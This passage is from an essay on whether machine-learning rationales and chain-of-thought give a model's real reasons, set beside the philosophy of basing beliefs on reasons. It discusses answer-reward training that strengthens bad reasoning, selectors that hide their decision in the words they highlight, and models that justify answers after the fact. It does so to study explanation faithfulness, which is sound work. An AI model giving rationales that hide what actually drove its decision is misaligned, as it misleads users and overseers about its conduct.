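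Cushman argued that rationalising can improve a person's later reasoning, and the gain from 68.8% to 72.5% is a similar effect in a machine. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because every answer the model rationalised came from an answer key, while people also rationalise their mistakes.

Keeping only the successful rationales approximates a form of reinforcement learning. For a question $x_i$ with correct answer $y_i$, the model samples a rationale $\hat r_i$ and an answer $\hat y_i$. To increase the expected number of correct answers $J$, training follows the gradient

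$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)\, \nabla \log p(\hat y_i, \hat r_i \mid x_i)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A correct answer makes the whole text, rationale included, more probable. Nothing in the formula measures whether the rationale is any good.

Developers of reasoning models apply the same principle more directly. The model writes many chains of thought, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful chains more probable. Developers may also reward other things, such as a required format, but they don't have to supply human explanations or hints. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) identifies sampling and verification as the core idea of Zelikman and colleagues' method. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses that method as a baseline and warns that this "accuracy-first" approach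 often harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. This matters for justification because someone who gives reasons should also convey how strongly those reasons support the conclusion.

### Comparison with human reasons

The methods differ in what corresponds to a person's reason and decision, and in what the training rewards.

| Method | Reason | Decision | What training rewards |
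|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | words selected from the text | rating | accurate ratings, few words, few breaks |
| Vafa and colleagues | smallest sufficient set of earlier words | next word | accurate next words |
| Ehsan and colleagues | sentence written after the move | move in a game | likeness to players' remarks |
| Camburu and colleagues | sentence written before or after the label | label | correct labels, likeness to human explanations |
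| Zelikman and colleagues | text written before the answer | answer | correct answers |
| Reasoning models | chain of thought | final answer | mainly correct answers |

These methods resemble human reasoning in several ways. They all produce rationales that a reader can examine and dispute, like a loan officer's letter. Rationales that come before the decision resemble deliberation, and those that come afterwards, as in the Frogger experiment, resemble justification. People also expect reasons to be brief, so a loan officer cites only what settled the case. And people learn to reason partly from other people's explanations and partly by finding out whether their conclusions were right.

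But a set of words is not an argument, which has premises that can be true or false and are meant to support a conclusion. The phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" asserts nothing by itself, and the reader has to supply the thought that an attractive colour merits a high rating. Camburu and colleagues give the example of a system that selects "person", "woman", "mountain" and "outdoors". The selection would look the same whether the system had learned that a woman is a person or, wrongly, that a person is a woman. The selection also doesn't show that "woman" goes with "person" and "mountain" with "outdoors".

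A short selection also tends to leave out evidence against the decision. The beer review mentions limited carbonation, which a reviewer defending five stars might have to explain away. If the encoder can already predict the rating from the colour, selecting this remark would only increase the penalty for length. Even if the generator selected it, the selection would not show which words favour the rating, which oppose it, or how much each matters.

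Full sentences can state these connections, but one written step may not support the next. Zelikman and colleagues collected examples in which their model gave the correct answer for bad reasons. Asked where a small dog would bark after a squirrel had run home, it wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and concluded "tree". In experiments where the model was given hints during training, it learned to copy the hinted answer regardless of the reasoning it had written. It wrote that people can wait for flights at an airport, then concluded that a man waiting for his wife to arrive from France was at a train station. Turri's Mr Lacy could have reasoned the same way, because his rule permits any conclusion from any two premises.

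How often such rationales earn a reward depends on the task. In long addition, a mistake in the working usually produces a wrong answer, so checking the answer indirectly checks the steps. But when Zelikman and colleagues sampled more varied rationales, bad working led to correct answers more often, and the model's written arithmetic gradually became meaningless. On questions with five options, a guess is right about 20% of the time, and the researchers acknowledge that the problem is worse with only two. A loan decision has two options, grant or refuse, so training on correct answers alone could reward many irrelevant sentences about income.

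People write bad explanations too. The human explanations for the everyday questions included "The only answer that makes sense", and another sentence appeared word for word more than 400 times. Judges preferred the model's rationales to the human ones, although the researchers did not conclude that the model was as good as people at giving reasons. A more important difference between people and networks is how their mistakes get corrected. If a colleague tells a loan officer that her second point does not follow from her first, she knows which step to fix. A reward for the final answer applies to the whole text, so when the answer is right, any bad steps become more probable along with the good ones.

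## How the rationale and the prediction depend on each other

A bad step in a rationale can make the answer wrong only if the answer depends on that step. Some systems write the rationale first, some write it after the answer, and some contain a component that predicts from the rationale without access to the rest of the input. Each arrangement blocks some kinds of influence, but none ensures that the stated reason is the real one.

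### Three orders

Let $x$ be the input, $r$ the rationale and $y$ the prediction.

| Order | Probability of $r$ and $y$ given $x$ | What it rules out | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason first | $p(r \mid x)\,p(y \mid r, x)$ | a written answer that the rationale then has to fit | a prediction that ignores the rationale |
| Answer first | $p(y \mid x)\,p(r \mid x, y)$ | any effect of the rationale on that answer | an accurate account of what produced the answer |
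| Rationale alone | $p(r \mid x)\,p(y \mid r)$ | any effect of the input on the prediction except through the rationale | a hidden decision that determines the rationale |

The reason-first and answer-first formulas both hold for any system that outputs a rationale and a prediction, because both follow from the product rule of probability. They are informative about dependence only if we read them as the order in which the program generates its output. The rationale-alone formula holds only if, given $r$, the rest of $x$ makes no difference to $y$.

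A reason written before the answer can affect it. But the rationale has no effect if $p(y \mid r, x)$ is the same for every $r$, which may be the case. Suppose a bank's model writes "the income is unstable" and refuses with probability 0.95. An engineer leaves the file as it is, changes the sentence to "the income is steady" and lets the model continue. If the probability of refusal is still 0.95, the sentence made no difference. Across thousands of files, "unstable" and "refuse" might still occur together, because certain postcodes make both more likely.

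If the probability falls to 0.2, the sentence affects the prediction. But the postcode may have led the model to write "unstable", in which case the postcode influences the prediction through the sentence without being named in it.

Reasoning models can also start from an answer and justify it while appearing to deduce it. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) examined questions about what people believe and intend, and found that models often justified one of the options provided instead of deducing the answer. Making the models think before matching their conclusion to an option counteracted this. The hinted rationales in Zelikman and colleagues' method also started from a known answer.

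A reasonable argument for writing the answer first is that a rationale has to support a particular answer. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) compared a network that output an answer and a rationale together with one that wrote a rationale from the question alone. On everyday questions with three options, a separate network picked the correct answer from the joint network's rationales 62.0% of the time, and from the other network's rationales 53.5% of the time. This suggests that having an answer helps a network write a relevant rationale, although a rationale could also point to the right answer more often because it restates it.

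Wiegreffe and colleagues also found that the joint network's answers and rationales were similarly robust to noise. They regard this association as necessary for a faithful rationale. It isn't sufficient, because the answer and the rationale could both depend on the same features of the input without depending on each other.

The rationale-alone design gives the clearest guarantee, but it suits some tasks badly. For example, one question asked what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to do, with the options "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The human rationale was that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. A network given only this rationale has to infer the question. Wiegreffe and colleagues' network answered 84.8% of such questions correctly when given human rationales alone, compared with 90.4% when it was also given the question. In a version with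 five options, the figures were 68.6% and 80.8%.

A network's use of the input as well as its rationale to make a prediction doesn't by itself show that the rationale is a sham. People write reasons for readers who already know the question. A loan officer's letter, for example, can give a genuine reason for her decision without repeating the whole file.

### Agreeing on a poor rationale

When one component receives only what another selects, the two have to learn together, and they can settle on a bad selection. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call this *interlocking* in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*. It affects Lei and colleagues' two-part design, whose generator and encoder are also called the *selector* and *predictor*.

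Suppose every beer review contains an informative passage about the smell and a spurious passage that only correlates with a good smell. The selector can pick either passage, and the predictor can be trained to use either. The table gives invented accuracies for the whole system.

| | Predictor tuned to the informative passage | Predictor tuned to the spurious passage |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks the informative passage | 0.9 | 0.5 |
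| Selector picks the spurious passage | 0.5 | 0.7 |

If training begins with the spurious passage, accuracy reaches 0.7 and stays there. If only the selector then switches to the other passage, the predictor receives text it was not trained on, and accuracy falls to 0.5. Accuracy also falls to 0.5 if only the predictor switches, because the selector still sends it the spurious passage. Accuracy would improve if both switched together, but the system is in what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can gain by changing alone.

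Gradual change does not help either. Let $q$ be the share of reviews for which the selector picks the informative passage. A predictor tuned to that passage has an accuracy of $0.5 + 0.4q$, and one tuned to the spurious passage has an accuracy of $0.7 - 0.2q$. The second predictor is better until $q$ reaches one third, so as $q$ rises from zero, the best available accuracy falls from 0.7 to about 0.63 before it climbs to 0.9. A procedure that follows small improvements therefore stays at $q = 0$.

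Yu and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If the predictor is always the best one for the current selector, the training loss is a concave function of the selection probabilities. For any single predictor, the expected loss is a straight line in $q$. The best predictor at each $q$ is the one whose line is lowest there, so the resulting loss curve is higher in the middle and lower at each end. Training reduces the loss and may end up at the wrong end.

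To provoke interlocking, the researchers planted a false clue in real beer reviews, putting a comma before most reviews with one label and a full stop before most reviews with the other. The first sentence of a review rarely concerns the smell, so a system explaining its verdict on the smell should rarely select it. When the punctuation matched the label in 70% of reviews, the standard system was 84.7% accurate, and people had judged 71.0% of the words it selected to be relevant. When the punctuation matched in 80% of reviews, the system selected the first sentence almost every time, and only 2.6% of the selected words were relevant. Accuracy was still 83.3%, so anyone monitoring only accuracy would have noticed very little.

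Their remedy adds a second predictor, which reads the whole text but gives some sentences more weight than others. Every sentence gets some weight, so this predictor can learn from passages that the selector leaves out. The selector learns through the second predictor, and training penalises disagreement between the two predictors. With the 80% clue, the share of relevant words rose from 2.6% to 59.7%. But after the researchers had trained the original predictor on first sentences alone for 20 rounds, the new system still selected the first sentence for 97% of reviews when judging palate. On unaltered reviews the improvement was moderate, from 73.6% to 79.3% for smell and from 55.5% to 64.2% for palate.

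### A decision hidden in the selection

A worse failure, called *label encoding*, can occur when the selector in effect makes the decision itself. For example, it could select a comma whenever the review is negative and a full stop whenever it is positive. Since most reviews contain both marks, the predictor can usually get the answer from the punctuation alone. The prediction then depends entirely on the rationale, as the design requires, but the rationale doesn't show what in the review led to the decision.

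Label encoding shows that words outside the rationale can affect a two-part system's prediction, because they can determine which words the selector picks. This undermines the common claim that words outside the rationale cannot have contributed to the prediction. Yu and colleagues call this guarantee a "certification of exclusion", and *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* likewise holds that the design makes the selected words responsible for the classification. The claim is true only of the predictor considered alone.

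*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, gives the example of an invented system that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In one review, the writer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and is only "disappointed" that it is so short. The word "Iran" leads the selector to treat the review as negative, but the selector has learned from human rationales that people don't cite such things. It passes on "disappointed" instead, and the predictor returns "negative". If the film had been about Hawaii, the system would have returned "positive". The example resembles the loan case, in which the postcode determines the decision, but adds a selector that picks an acceptable-looking reason from the file.

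Jacovi and Goldberg also looked for signs of encoding in real systems. They trained another classifier to predict each system's output from the positions of the highlighted words alone. For Lei and colleagues' method on film reviews, its accuracy was 69%, where chance was 50%. Counts of words, punctuation marks and capital letters in the highlighted text predicted the output with 58% accuracy, compared with 51% for the same counts over the full review. They acknowledge that this does not prove that the predictor uses such signals. Reviewers may tend to put complaints in a particular place, which would make position informative even if the system encoded nothing in it.

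They argue that a reader may take a highlight as a summary made before any decision, or as evidence chosen to support one, but the two-part design guarantees neither. A selector trained on the task can make its own prediction before it selects the highlight. "Select, then predict" then becomes "predict, select, predict", and the visible prediction only repeats what the selector already decided.

They propose that the predictor should decide first, using the full text. The selector then finds words from which the same predictor would give the same answer. This prevents the selector from secretly making the decision through its choice of words, and it doesn't reduce the predictor's accuracy. But the selected words are now only evidence that would have been enough for that answer. A network might refuse an applicant because of the postcode in his full file. If it would also refuse him on his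 income alone, the check would approve "income" as the rationale.

Zheng and colleagues want to keep the rationale before the prediction, but they are just as sceptical of the usual design. In their counterexample, an opaque classifier reads a whole review and decides whether it is positive or negative. A selector then picks the first word if the verdict is positive and the first two words if it is negative, and a second classifier learns to recover the verdict from the selected words. Nobody would accept those words as an explanation. If the selector instead picks the three most positive or most negative words, according to the same hidden verdict, the output looks sensible, but the decision is just as opaque. They conclude that we can't treat a rationale as an explanation unless we understand how the selector chose it.

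To find out how well people understand real selectors, researchers replaced single words in sentences from film reviews with near-synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative". When the prediction stayed the same, one system's rationale still changed in about 34% of cases and another's in 23%. In the first system, over 70% of the changes affected words other than the one replaced. Graduate students with knowledge of machine learning saw ten examples and then tried to pick the system's real selection from each pair they were shown. They were right on 45 of 80 pairs, little better than guessing.

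These experiments show that the selectors were unpredictable, but not that they encoded answers. Human judges agreed that the original rationale would still support the verdict after a word had changed, but a different rationale could support it too. Someone defending a film might quote one line today and another tomorrow without having made up either reason. The systems also performed poorly, with accuracies of 47% and 43% on a five-point scale.

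People may not meet this standard either, since nobody understands how a juror's attention settles on one piece of testimony. But courts let both sides collect evidence. If a clerk had already made up his mind and gave the judge only supporting documents, the opposing lawyer would produce the others. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) describes a somewhat similar method. One component looks for the words that most support a positive prediction and another for those that most support a negative one, regardless of what a trained predictor chose. A reader therefore can't infer the prediction from the existence of a rationale, but can compare the cases for each side.

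The simplest way for a free-text rationale to encode the prediction is to state the answer. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) reports experiments in which models completed problems from shorter or longer rewrites of the reasoning. Between 60% and 80% of the rewrites contained the correct number. If longer rewrites helped only by giving the model more chances to copy the answer, their advantage over shorter ones should have been greatest when the answer appeared. In 29 of 32 comparisons, it was greater when the answer did not appear. When the answer did appear, the models were nearly always right with either length, so there was little room for improvement. The cases without the answer are good evidence that the models used something else in the text.

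### When a verdict changes the reasons

None of the three orders describes people very well, because people often develop their verdict and their reasons together. In 1999 the psychologists Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon published experiments in which students decided an invented lawsuit. A software company had sued an investor for posting a damaging message about it on an electronic bulletin board. The students rated arguments on the disputed points, including whether such a board is more like a newspaper or a telephone network, first in isolation and again after reaching a verdict.

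After reaching a verdict, students tended to change their ratings to favour the arguments for the side they had chosen, whether that was the company or the investor. Their memories of their earlier ratings shifted in the same direction, so they would have underestimated how much they had changed. In a 2001 follow-up, Simon, Holyoak and colleagues found similar shifts in students who had not yet decided, and even in students who had only tried to memorise or understand the case. The effect is therefore more than people defending a decision they have already announced.

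Holyoak and Simon explained this with constraint-satisfaction models, in which arguments and verdicts support or inhibit each other until they settle into a coherent state. Because influence runs in both directions, it makes little sense to ask which came first. Language models that search for information may show a similar effect. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) reports cases in which thinking activated a strong prior assumption, and the model then wrote a search query to confirm it. Without thinking, the same model issued a neutral query and found the answer.

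Trying to give reasons for a verdict can also lead someone to abandon it. American judges say that an opinion "won't write" when a judge has voted for an outcome but finds, while drafting, that the grounds don't support it. In *Lee v. Weisman*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1992, Justice Anthony Kennedy was assigned to write a majority opinion allowing a prayer at a school graduation. He told a colleague that his draft looked quite wrong, changed his vote and wrote the opinion that held the prayer unconstitutional. He might have come to doubt the outcome for some other reason and then found the draft unconvincing. But writing an opinion at least gives a judge a chance to discover that the reasons are inadequate and change the outcome, which voting alone would not.

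### When reasons make the verdict worse

Analysing the reasons for a verdict before giving it can make the verdict worse. In 1991, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. The average correlation with the experts was 0.55 for students who simply rated the jams, but 0.11 for those who first analysed why they liked or disliked each one. In a second study, students who analysed their reasons when choosing courses were less likely to pick the ones that former students had rated highly.

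Wilson and Schooler thought that people look for reasons that are plausible and easy to put into words, and then adjust their preferences to match. Someone may find it easier to mention that a jam is lumpy than to describe its taste, and so give lumpiness too much weight. The second study doesn't depend on experts, so it avoids the question of whether they are the right authority on what a student should enjoy.

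Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, looked for the same effect in chain of thought. They gave language models, some of which could also read images, versions of six kinds of task in which thinking in words can make people do worse. Chain of thought clearly reduced the models' performance on three of the six.

One of these tasks shows particularly well how a reason can mislead. Models had to learn the labels of ten vehicles by guessing and receiving feedback. One feature predicted the label for 80% of the vehicles, while the licence plate identified each vehicle. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, needed an average of 2.9 passes through the list when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned first. The right answers were in the text it was given, but even after 15 passes with reasoning it labelled only about eight in ten vehicles correctly, as one would expect if it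 applied the general rule and ignored the exceptions. When the researchers firmly told it to match licence plates, reasoning no longer hurt its performance.

In another task, models judged whether strings of letters followed a hidden pattern. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4% when it used chain of thought. People who try to put such patterns into words also do worse. In the third task, all six models tested became worse at recognising a face when they reasoned in words, although for one the difference could have been due to chance.

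The parallel has limits. Liu and colleagues did not use the jam task. In their most similar task, models chose the best of four flats from long lists of features, and reasoning mostly helped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 81% to 95% when the best flat was clearly better than the rest. People who deliberate over so many features may forget some, while the models had the whole list available and could add up the scores. Reasoning also raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53% to 94% on one set of logical-consistency problems, although people become worse at spotting an inconsistency when they first have to explain how both statements could be true.

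Results for newer models are equally mixed. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, one model did worse with its thinking mode on, and another performed almost identically with and without it. *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended thinking helped with questions about social intent but sometimes replaced a correct first answer to a trick question with a wrong one. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) found only limited evidence that overthinking significantly reduced accuracy in the Qwen3 models. Extended thinking seems to reduce accuracy on tasks where the considerations that are easiest to state are not the ones that matter.

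### When mutual adjustment is circular

Some philosophers think that judgements and principles ought to influence each other. In 1955 Nelson Goodman argued that we justify rules of inference by their fit with the inferences we accept, and justify inferences by their fit with the rules. If a rule allows an inference we cannot accept, we change the rule, and if an inference breaks a rule we are unwilling to change, we give up the inference. Goodman admitted that this justification is circular but thought the circle was virtuous. John Rawls later applied the method to ethics and called its end point *reflective equilibrium*.

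Critics reply that bad judgements can also fit together. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett pointed out in 1980 that some people might, on reflection, accept both the gambler's fallacy and a principle that supports it, such as that red becomes more likely after a run of black. Similarly, a selector and predictor that have interlocked on the spurious passage are in equilibrium, so their agreement is no evidence that they have found the right passage.

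A calculation shows where legitimate adjustment ends. Suppose a loan officer initially thinks an applicant is as likely to default as to repay. She then sees bank records that are nine times as probable if he will default, which raises her estimate to 90%. A former landlord writes that the applicant will default. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the landlord knows, and that otherwise he is guessing at random. The chance of such a letter is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$ if the applicant will default and 0.25 if he won't. The letter therefore triples the odds from 9:1 to 27:1, or about 96%. Her confidence that the landlord knows should also rise, to

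$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.64.$$

So the officer is right to trust the landlord's evidence more because the rest of the file agrees with it, but she should not count that agreement twice. If she weighed the letter again using 64% instead of 50%, the odds would rise to about 41:1. By repeating this, she could approach certainty without learning anything new.

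This defence applies only when the considerations bear on each other. Whether a bulletin board resembles a newspaper is no evidence about whether a message on it ruined a company. Holyoak and Simon's students had also all read the same case. Their views of the arguments still moved in opposite directions depending on their verdicts, and much of that movement looks circular.

To detect circularity, we can check whether the stated reason could have changed the answer. The engineer's rerun of the loan model with steady earnings does this, as long as the model can write a new rationale. If the model cites the applicant's debts once his income is steady, and his short employment once his debts are gone, while the probability of refusal stays the same, then none of these reasons could have changed the outcome.

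The engineer should compare probabilities because the verdict can stay the same even when a good reason is removed. For example, an applicant with both an unstable income and heavy debts, either of which is enough for a refusal, will still be refused if only one is corrected. If the probabilities hardly change either, the engineer can remove both reasons and see whether the verdict changes.

She should also edit the rationale directly, changing its meaning and its wording separately. In the comma code, replacing the comma with a full stop reverses the answer, so a test that only checked whether an edit changes the answer would count punctuation as a reason. If the rationale works through its meaning, reversing what it says should change the probability of refusal, while paraphrasing it should leave that probability nearly the same.

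An answer can pass the test and still be a bad one. The jam tasters' reasons changed their verdicts, and so did GPT-4o's general rule about vehicles. An answer-first system could also be redesigned to pass. In Jacovi and Goldberg's design, the check on the highlighted words constrains only the selector, and the verdict stays the same whatever the selector finds. A designer could instead make the network reconsider its verdict when it fails to find supporting words, somewhat as a judge reconsiders a ruling after finding that they can't write an opinion to justify it.

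## What it takes to conclude something for a reason

Suppose the bank replaces its model, the postcode network, with an income network, whose refusals depend on the income record and not on the postcode. When the income network refuses someone "because the applicant's income is unstable", the unstable income did lead to the refusal. But it could still be only a cause, like the loan officer's missed lunch, and not the network's reason. Epistemologists have long tried to work out what else is needed for a cause to be someone's reason for a conclusion. They developed their proposals for people, and some apply to networks more easily than others.

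### Causes that go astray

Most theories of the basing relation between a belief and its reasons are causal. Some philosophers require the reason to have produced the belief, but more require it to sustain the belief, as a rope holds up a hanging plant (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's comparison). Forgotten evidence is a problem for sustaining theories. Most people who believe that tigers are native to Asia don't remember where they learned it, yet they seem justified in believing it.

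A worse problem affects both versions. In an example by Alvin Plantinga, he suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, drops his tea and scalds his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helps cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it is not his evidence for that belief. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*, and have found it very hard to say in general what makes a chain deviant.

Kevin McCain's solution is that a reason must cause the belief directly, with no intermediate cause. This seems to exclude too much. If Sally infers $q$ from $p$ and then $t$ from $q$, her belief in $p$ causes her belief in $t$ only through $q$, so on McCain's theory she does not base $t$ on $p$. By the same standard, the opening lines of a long proof would not be among the reasons for the theorem at the end. McCain replies that Sally's belief in $t$ still depends on $p$.

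Requiring one belief to cause the other directly doesn't exclude enough either. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, repeats Turri's example in which some neurons malfunction and Wilt's belief that the lettuce has wilted directly causes him to believe that the Patriots will win twelve games. Turri excludes this case by requiring the causing to manifest a cognitive trait, meaning a settled disposition to form beliefs in a certain way, which a random malfunction doesn't do. But Sylvan (2016), in *Epistemic Reasons II*, describes a pessimist who thinks "yet so much food is bad" whenever he thinks "some food is good". The pessimist has a settled disposition, but the thought about good food is not his reason for the thought about bad food.

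Trained networks are more like the pessimist than like Wilt. They rarely malfunction at random, and nearly everything they do manifests some disposition that training produced, including the postcode network's response to postcodes. We need to know whether a stable disposition is a way of using reasons or just a habit of association.

### Lehrer's lawyer

In 1971 Keith Lehrer argued that a reason need not cause a belief at all. He imagined a superstitious lawyer whose client is on trial for eight gruesome murders. The evidence points to the client in the first seven cases, and everyone assumes that he committed the eighth murder too. The lawyer consults his cards, in which he has absolute faith, and concludes that the client didn't commit the eighth. He then re-examines the evidence and finds a complicated line of reasoning that shows this is true. He recognises that the reasoning is good,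 but he so badly wants the killer of all eight victims to have been found that it could not convince him on its own, and only his faith in the cards sustains his belief. Lehrer thought that the reasoning nevertheless gives the lawyer knowledge.

Alvin Goldman replied that if the lawyer believes his client is innocent solely because of the cards, it seems wrong to say that he knows it, or even that his belief is justified. This is persuasive. The lawyer has a good argument, understands it, and could use it to justify his client's innocence to a court, but he would go on believing even if a colleague found a fatal flaw in it.

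Marshall Swain proposed a counterfactual theory to preserve Lehrer's verdict. On this theory, a belief is based on a reason if the reason causes it, or would have caused it if the actual causes had been absent and the person had still held the belief. To apply this to the lawyer, we imagine that he believes in his client's innocence without the cards. His desire to have found the killer would have prevented this belief, so we have to imagine that the desire is gone too. The argument would then have convinced him.

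Joseph Tolliver objected to Swain's theory with the case of a physics student who measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period, the time it takes to complete a swing. Her belief about the period rests on her belief about the length. She also knows how to calculate a length from a period. Tolliver claimed that if she had held both beliefs without taking the measurement, her belief about the period would have caused her belief about the length. Swain's theory then implies that her belief about the length rests on the period she calculated from it, even though she got the length from a ruler. For the same reason, the theory could count a rationale as the basis of a network's answer even when the network composed the rationale to fit the answer.

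Swain's condition is also hard to test on a machine. The engineer's reruns showed that the unstable income alone was not enough for a refusal. But Swain asks what would have caused the refusal if it had happened anyway. To answer, we would have to imagine a network with different weights, and we would have no basis for choosing them.

A different lesson from the lawyer example motivates *doxastic* theories. On the simplest version, a belief rests on a reason if the believer thinks it is a good reason for holding that belief. This condition seems too easy to satisfy. Ezekiel accepts whatever his cult leader tells him. When the leader tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes, Ezekiel comes to think so, but he surely doesn't hold all his other beliefs for that reason. The simplest version would also count some post-hoc rationalisations as true. If the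 postcode network believed that an unstable income is a good reason to refuse, its refusal would rest on the income even though the income had no effect.

Keith Korcz holds that a person can conclude something for a reason through either a suitable cause or a suitable belief about the reason. The belief must come from the reason and the conclusion themselves, so Ezekiel's, which came from his leader, does not qualify. Critics find the combination ad hoc, and Korcz must still say which causes are suitable.

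### Taking premises to support a conclusion

People often acquire reasons by inference. In 2014 Paul Boghossian proposed the *taking condition*, which requires someone who infers to take the premises to support the conclusion, and to draw the conclusion because of this. In *What Reasoning Might Be*, Valaris finds the same idea in Gottlob Frege, who described inferring as making a judgement because we recognise that other truths justify it.

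The condition seems to explain how inference differs from association. In Boghossian's example, a depressive thinks "I am having so much fun", and this regularly makes him think that there is so much suffering in the world. Boghossian says the depressive doesn't infer the second thought from the first, because he doesn't take the first to support the second.

A further argument concerns responsibility. We can criticise someone as hasty or biased when she draws a bad inference. If she misreads the emotion on a stranger's face, the mistake is more like a visual illusion, because she has no insight into how she reached the judgement. Valaris thinks this difference makes sense only if inferring expresses the reasoner's own view of what her evidence supports.

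But what kind of state is "taking"? If it is a further belief, the condition runs into a puzzle that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. With Socrates in place of Carroll's geometry, Achilles gets a tortoise to accept two premises:

- (A) If Socrates is human, he is mortal.
- (B) Socrates is human.

The tortoise refuses to conclude Z, that Socrates is mortal. Achilles points out that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise accepts this, writes it down as premise C, and asks why it should now accept Z. Achilles then needs a premise D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and so on without end. However many premises the tortoise accepts, it still has to draw the conclusion.

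Titus and Carter, in *What the Tortoise Should Do*, ask the same question about theories of what it is to base a belief on reasons. If believing A and B is not enough for someone to believe Z for those reasons, how could one more belief be enough? The extra belief might also produce the conclusion blindly, through what they call a "widget". They argue that theories that mention only causes count widget cases as basing, while theories that add a belief that the reasons support the conclusion demand too much of the reasoner and threaten a regress. Their solution is to describe basing from the outset as the exercise of a mental competence that involves the reasoner's perspective on what her reasons support, rather than define it in terms of neutral causes.

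Smithies distinguishes two regresses that Boghossian has to stop, one of which concerns justification. If every inference needs a justified belief that the premises support the conclusion, and that belief needs an inference to justify it, nobody can ever start. Boghossian answers that taking the premises to support the conclusion is an intuition, which can justify a belief without needing justification itself. Valaris gives a reason to doubt this. Tom believes that certain spots on a face are the mark of a demon and mean that the person will soon die. He sees such spots on Bob, who happens to have a fatal disease that causes them. It seems to Tom that the spots are evidence that Bob will soon die, and they are, but his conclusion is unjustified because his view of the evidence is irrational. An intuition is a seeming, and a seeming can't be irrational, so taking must be something that can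 be, such as a belief.

The other regress arises because a reasoner who takes $p$ to support $q$ still has to combine this with $p$ to reach $q$, and that looks like another inference. Boghossian compares her to a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left, and whose intention guides him without any inference. Smithies replies that the player also has to believe that the ball is coming to his left, and that combining this belief with the intention has the form of an inference, however fast it happens. Boghossian has also suggested treating rule-following as something we cannot analyse further. That stops the regress but, as Titus and Carter object, it leaves basing unexplained.

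### Toddlers, dogs and sleepers

Even if the regresses can be stopped, the taking condition may require too much of ordinary thinkers. A toddler hears the front door open and says "Dada!" A dog hears the same sound and fetches a ball. Smithies argues that both know who is at the door, that they could hardly know this without inferring it, and that neither has a concept of support. An adult may go to bed wondering whether the forecast will make a friend cancel tomorrow's bike ride, and wake up knowing that it will, without having thought about it in between.

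Boghossian could say that only creatures we hold responsible for their reasoning really infer. Smithies thinks the same argument would wrongly imply that toddlers don't act for reasons, since we don't blame them for what they do. He adds that the taking condition doesn't separate inference from association. Suppose the depressive believes he is having fun and mistakenly takes this to support the belief that there is suffering. If these two states together triggered the belief that he was King of Spain, that would be association. It would still be association if they triggered the belief that there is suffering.

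These objections make the taking condition a better account of careful, critical reasoning than of inference in general. They don't by themselves show that neural networks can conclude something for a reason. Smithies still requires representations to depend causally on one another in the right way, and he doubts that anyone can define that way. The representations must also belong to the thinker as a whole and be accessible to consciousness.

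Sylvan looks for a middle way, on which a thinker can treat something as a reason without having the concept of a reason, just as a cat can treat a mouse as prey without having the concept of prey. Sylvan holds that to infer $q$ from $p$ is to exercise a competence at conforming to a rule that recommends believing $q$ given $p$. Someone can be competent at conforming to a bad rule, just as they can be good at a silly game. Sylvan takes competence as basic, which is also a drawback, though it may explain more than Boghossian's basic notion of rule-following.

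### Accounts that do not start from beliefs

Other philosophers look at how one representation leads to another, rather than at the thinker's view of her reasons. Millière and Buckner survey three such proposals.

Nicholas Shea distinguishes two kinds of computation. A *content-specific* computation is good or bad because of the particular things its input and output are about. One example is a language model's learned disposition to write "cat" after "Curiosity killed the". A *non-content-specific* computation applies the same procedure whatever the subject. Modus ponens, the rule that leads from "$p$" and "if $p$ then $q$" to "$q$", works equally well for claims about Socrates and claims about interest rates. Millière and Buckner connect non-content-specific computations with the flexibility that people expect of reasoning.

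Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum set stricter requirements. Their *bare inferential transitions* must be non-content-specific, operate on representations built from parts, as sentences are, and follow a logical rule that tends to preserve truth. The thinker need not be aware of the rule or take the premises to support the conclusion.

Buckner, who co-wrote the survey, has proposed a *lower bound* for inference, a minimum standard meant to include animals without language. Under this standard, an animal can infer by using something like a mental map to judge how similar a new situation is to familiar ones, and by following rules of thumb that suit its environment. To meet it, a language model would need procedures that respond to the structure of a problem and generalise to new problems, not just memorised pairs of inputs and outputs.

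### What researchers found inside two networks

Because these proposals concern processing, researchers can test them by intervening inside a network. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 450,000 programs of 17 lines each. A program might contain the lines "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", scattered among irrelevant assignments, and end with a query for the value of z. To answer, the model had to follow a chain of one to four steps.

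The model first learned only to answer with a digit, and was right about 12% of the time. It then began picking digits from each program's first two lines. This raised its accuracy to 56%, because the researchers' method of generating programs tended to put the answers to long chains near the top. Finally, its accuracy rose to over 99.9% on programs it had not seen.

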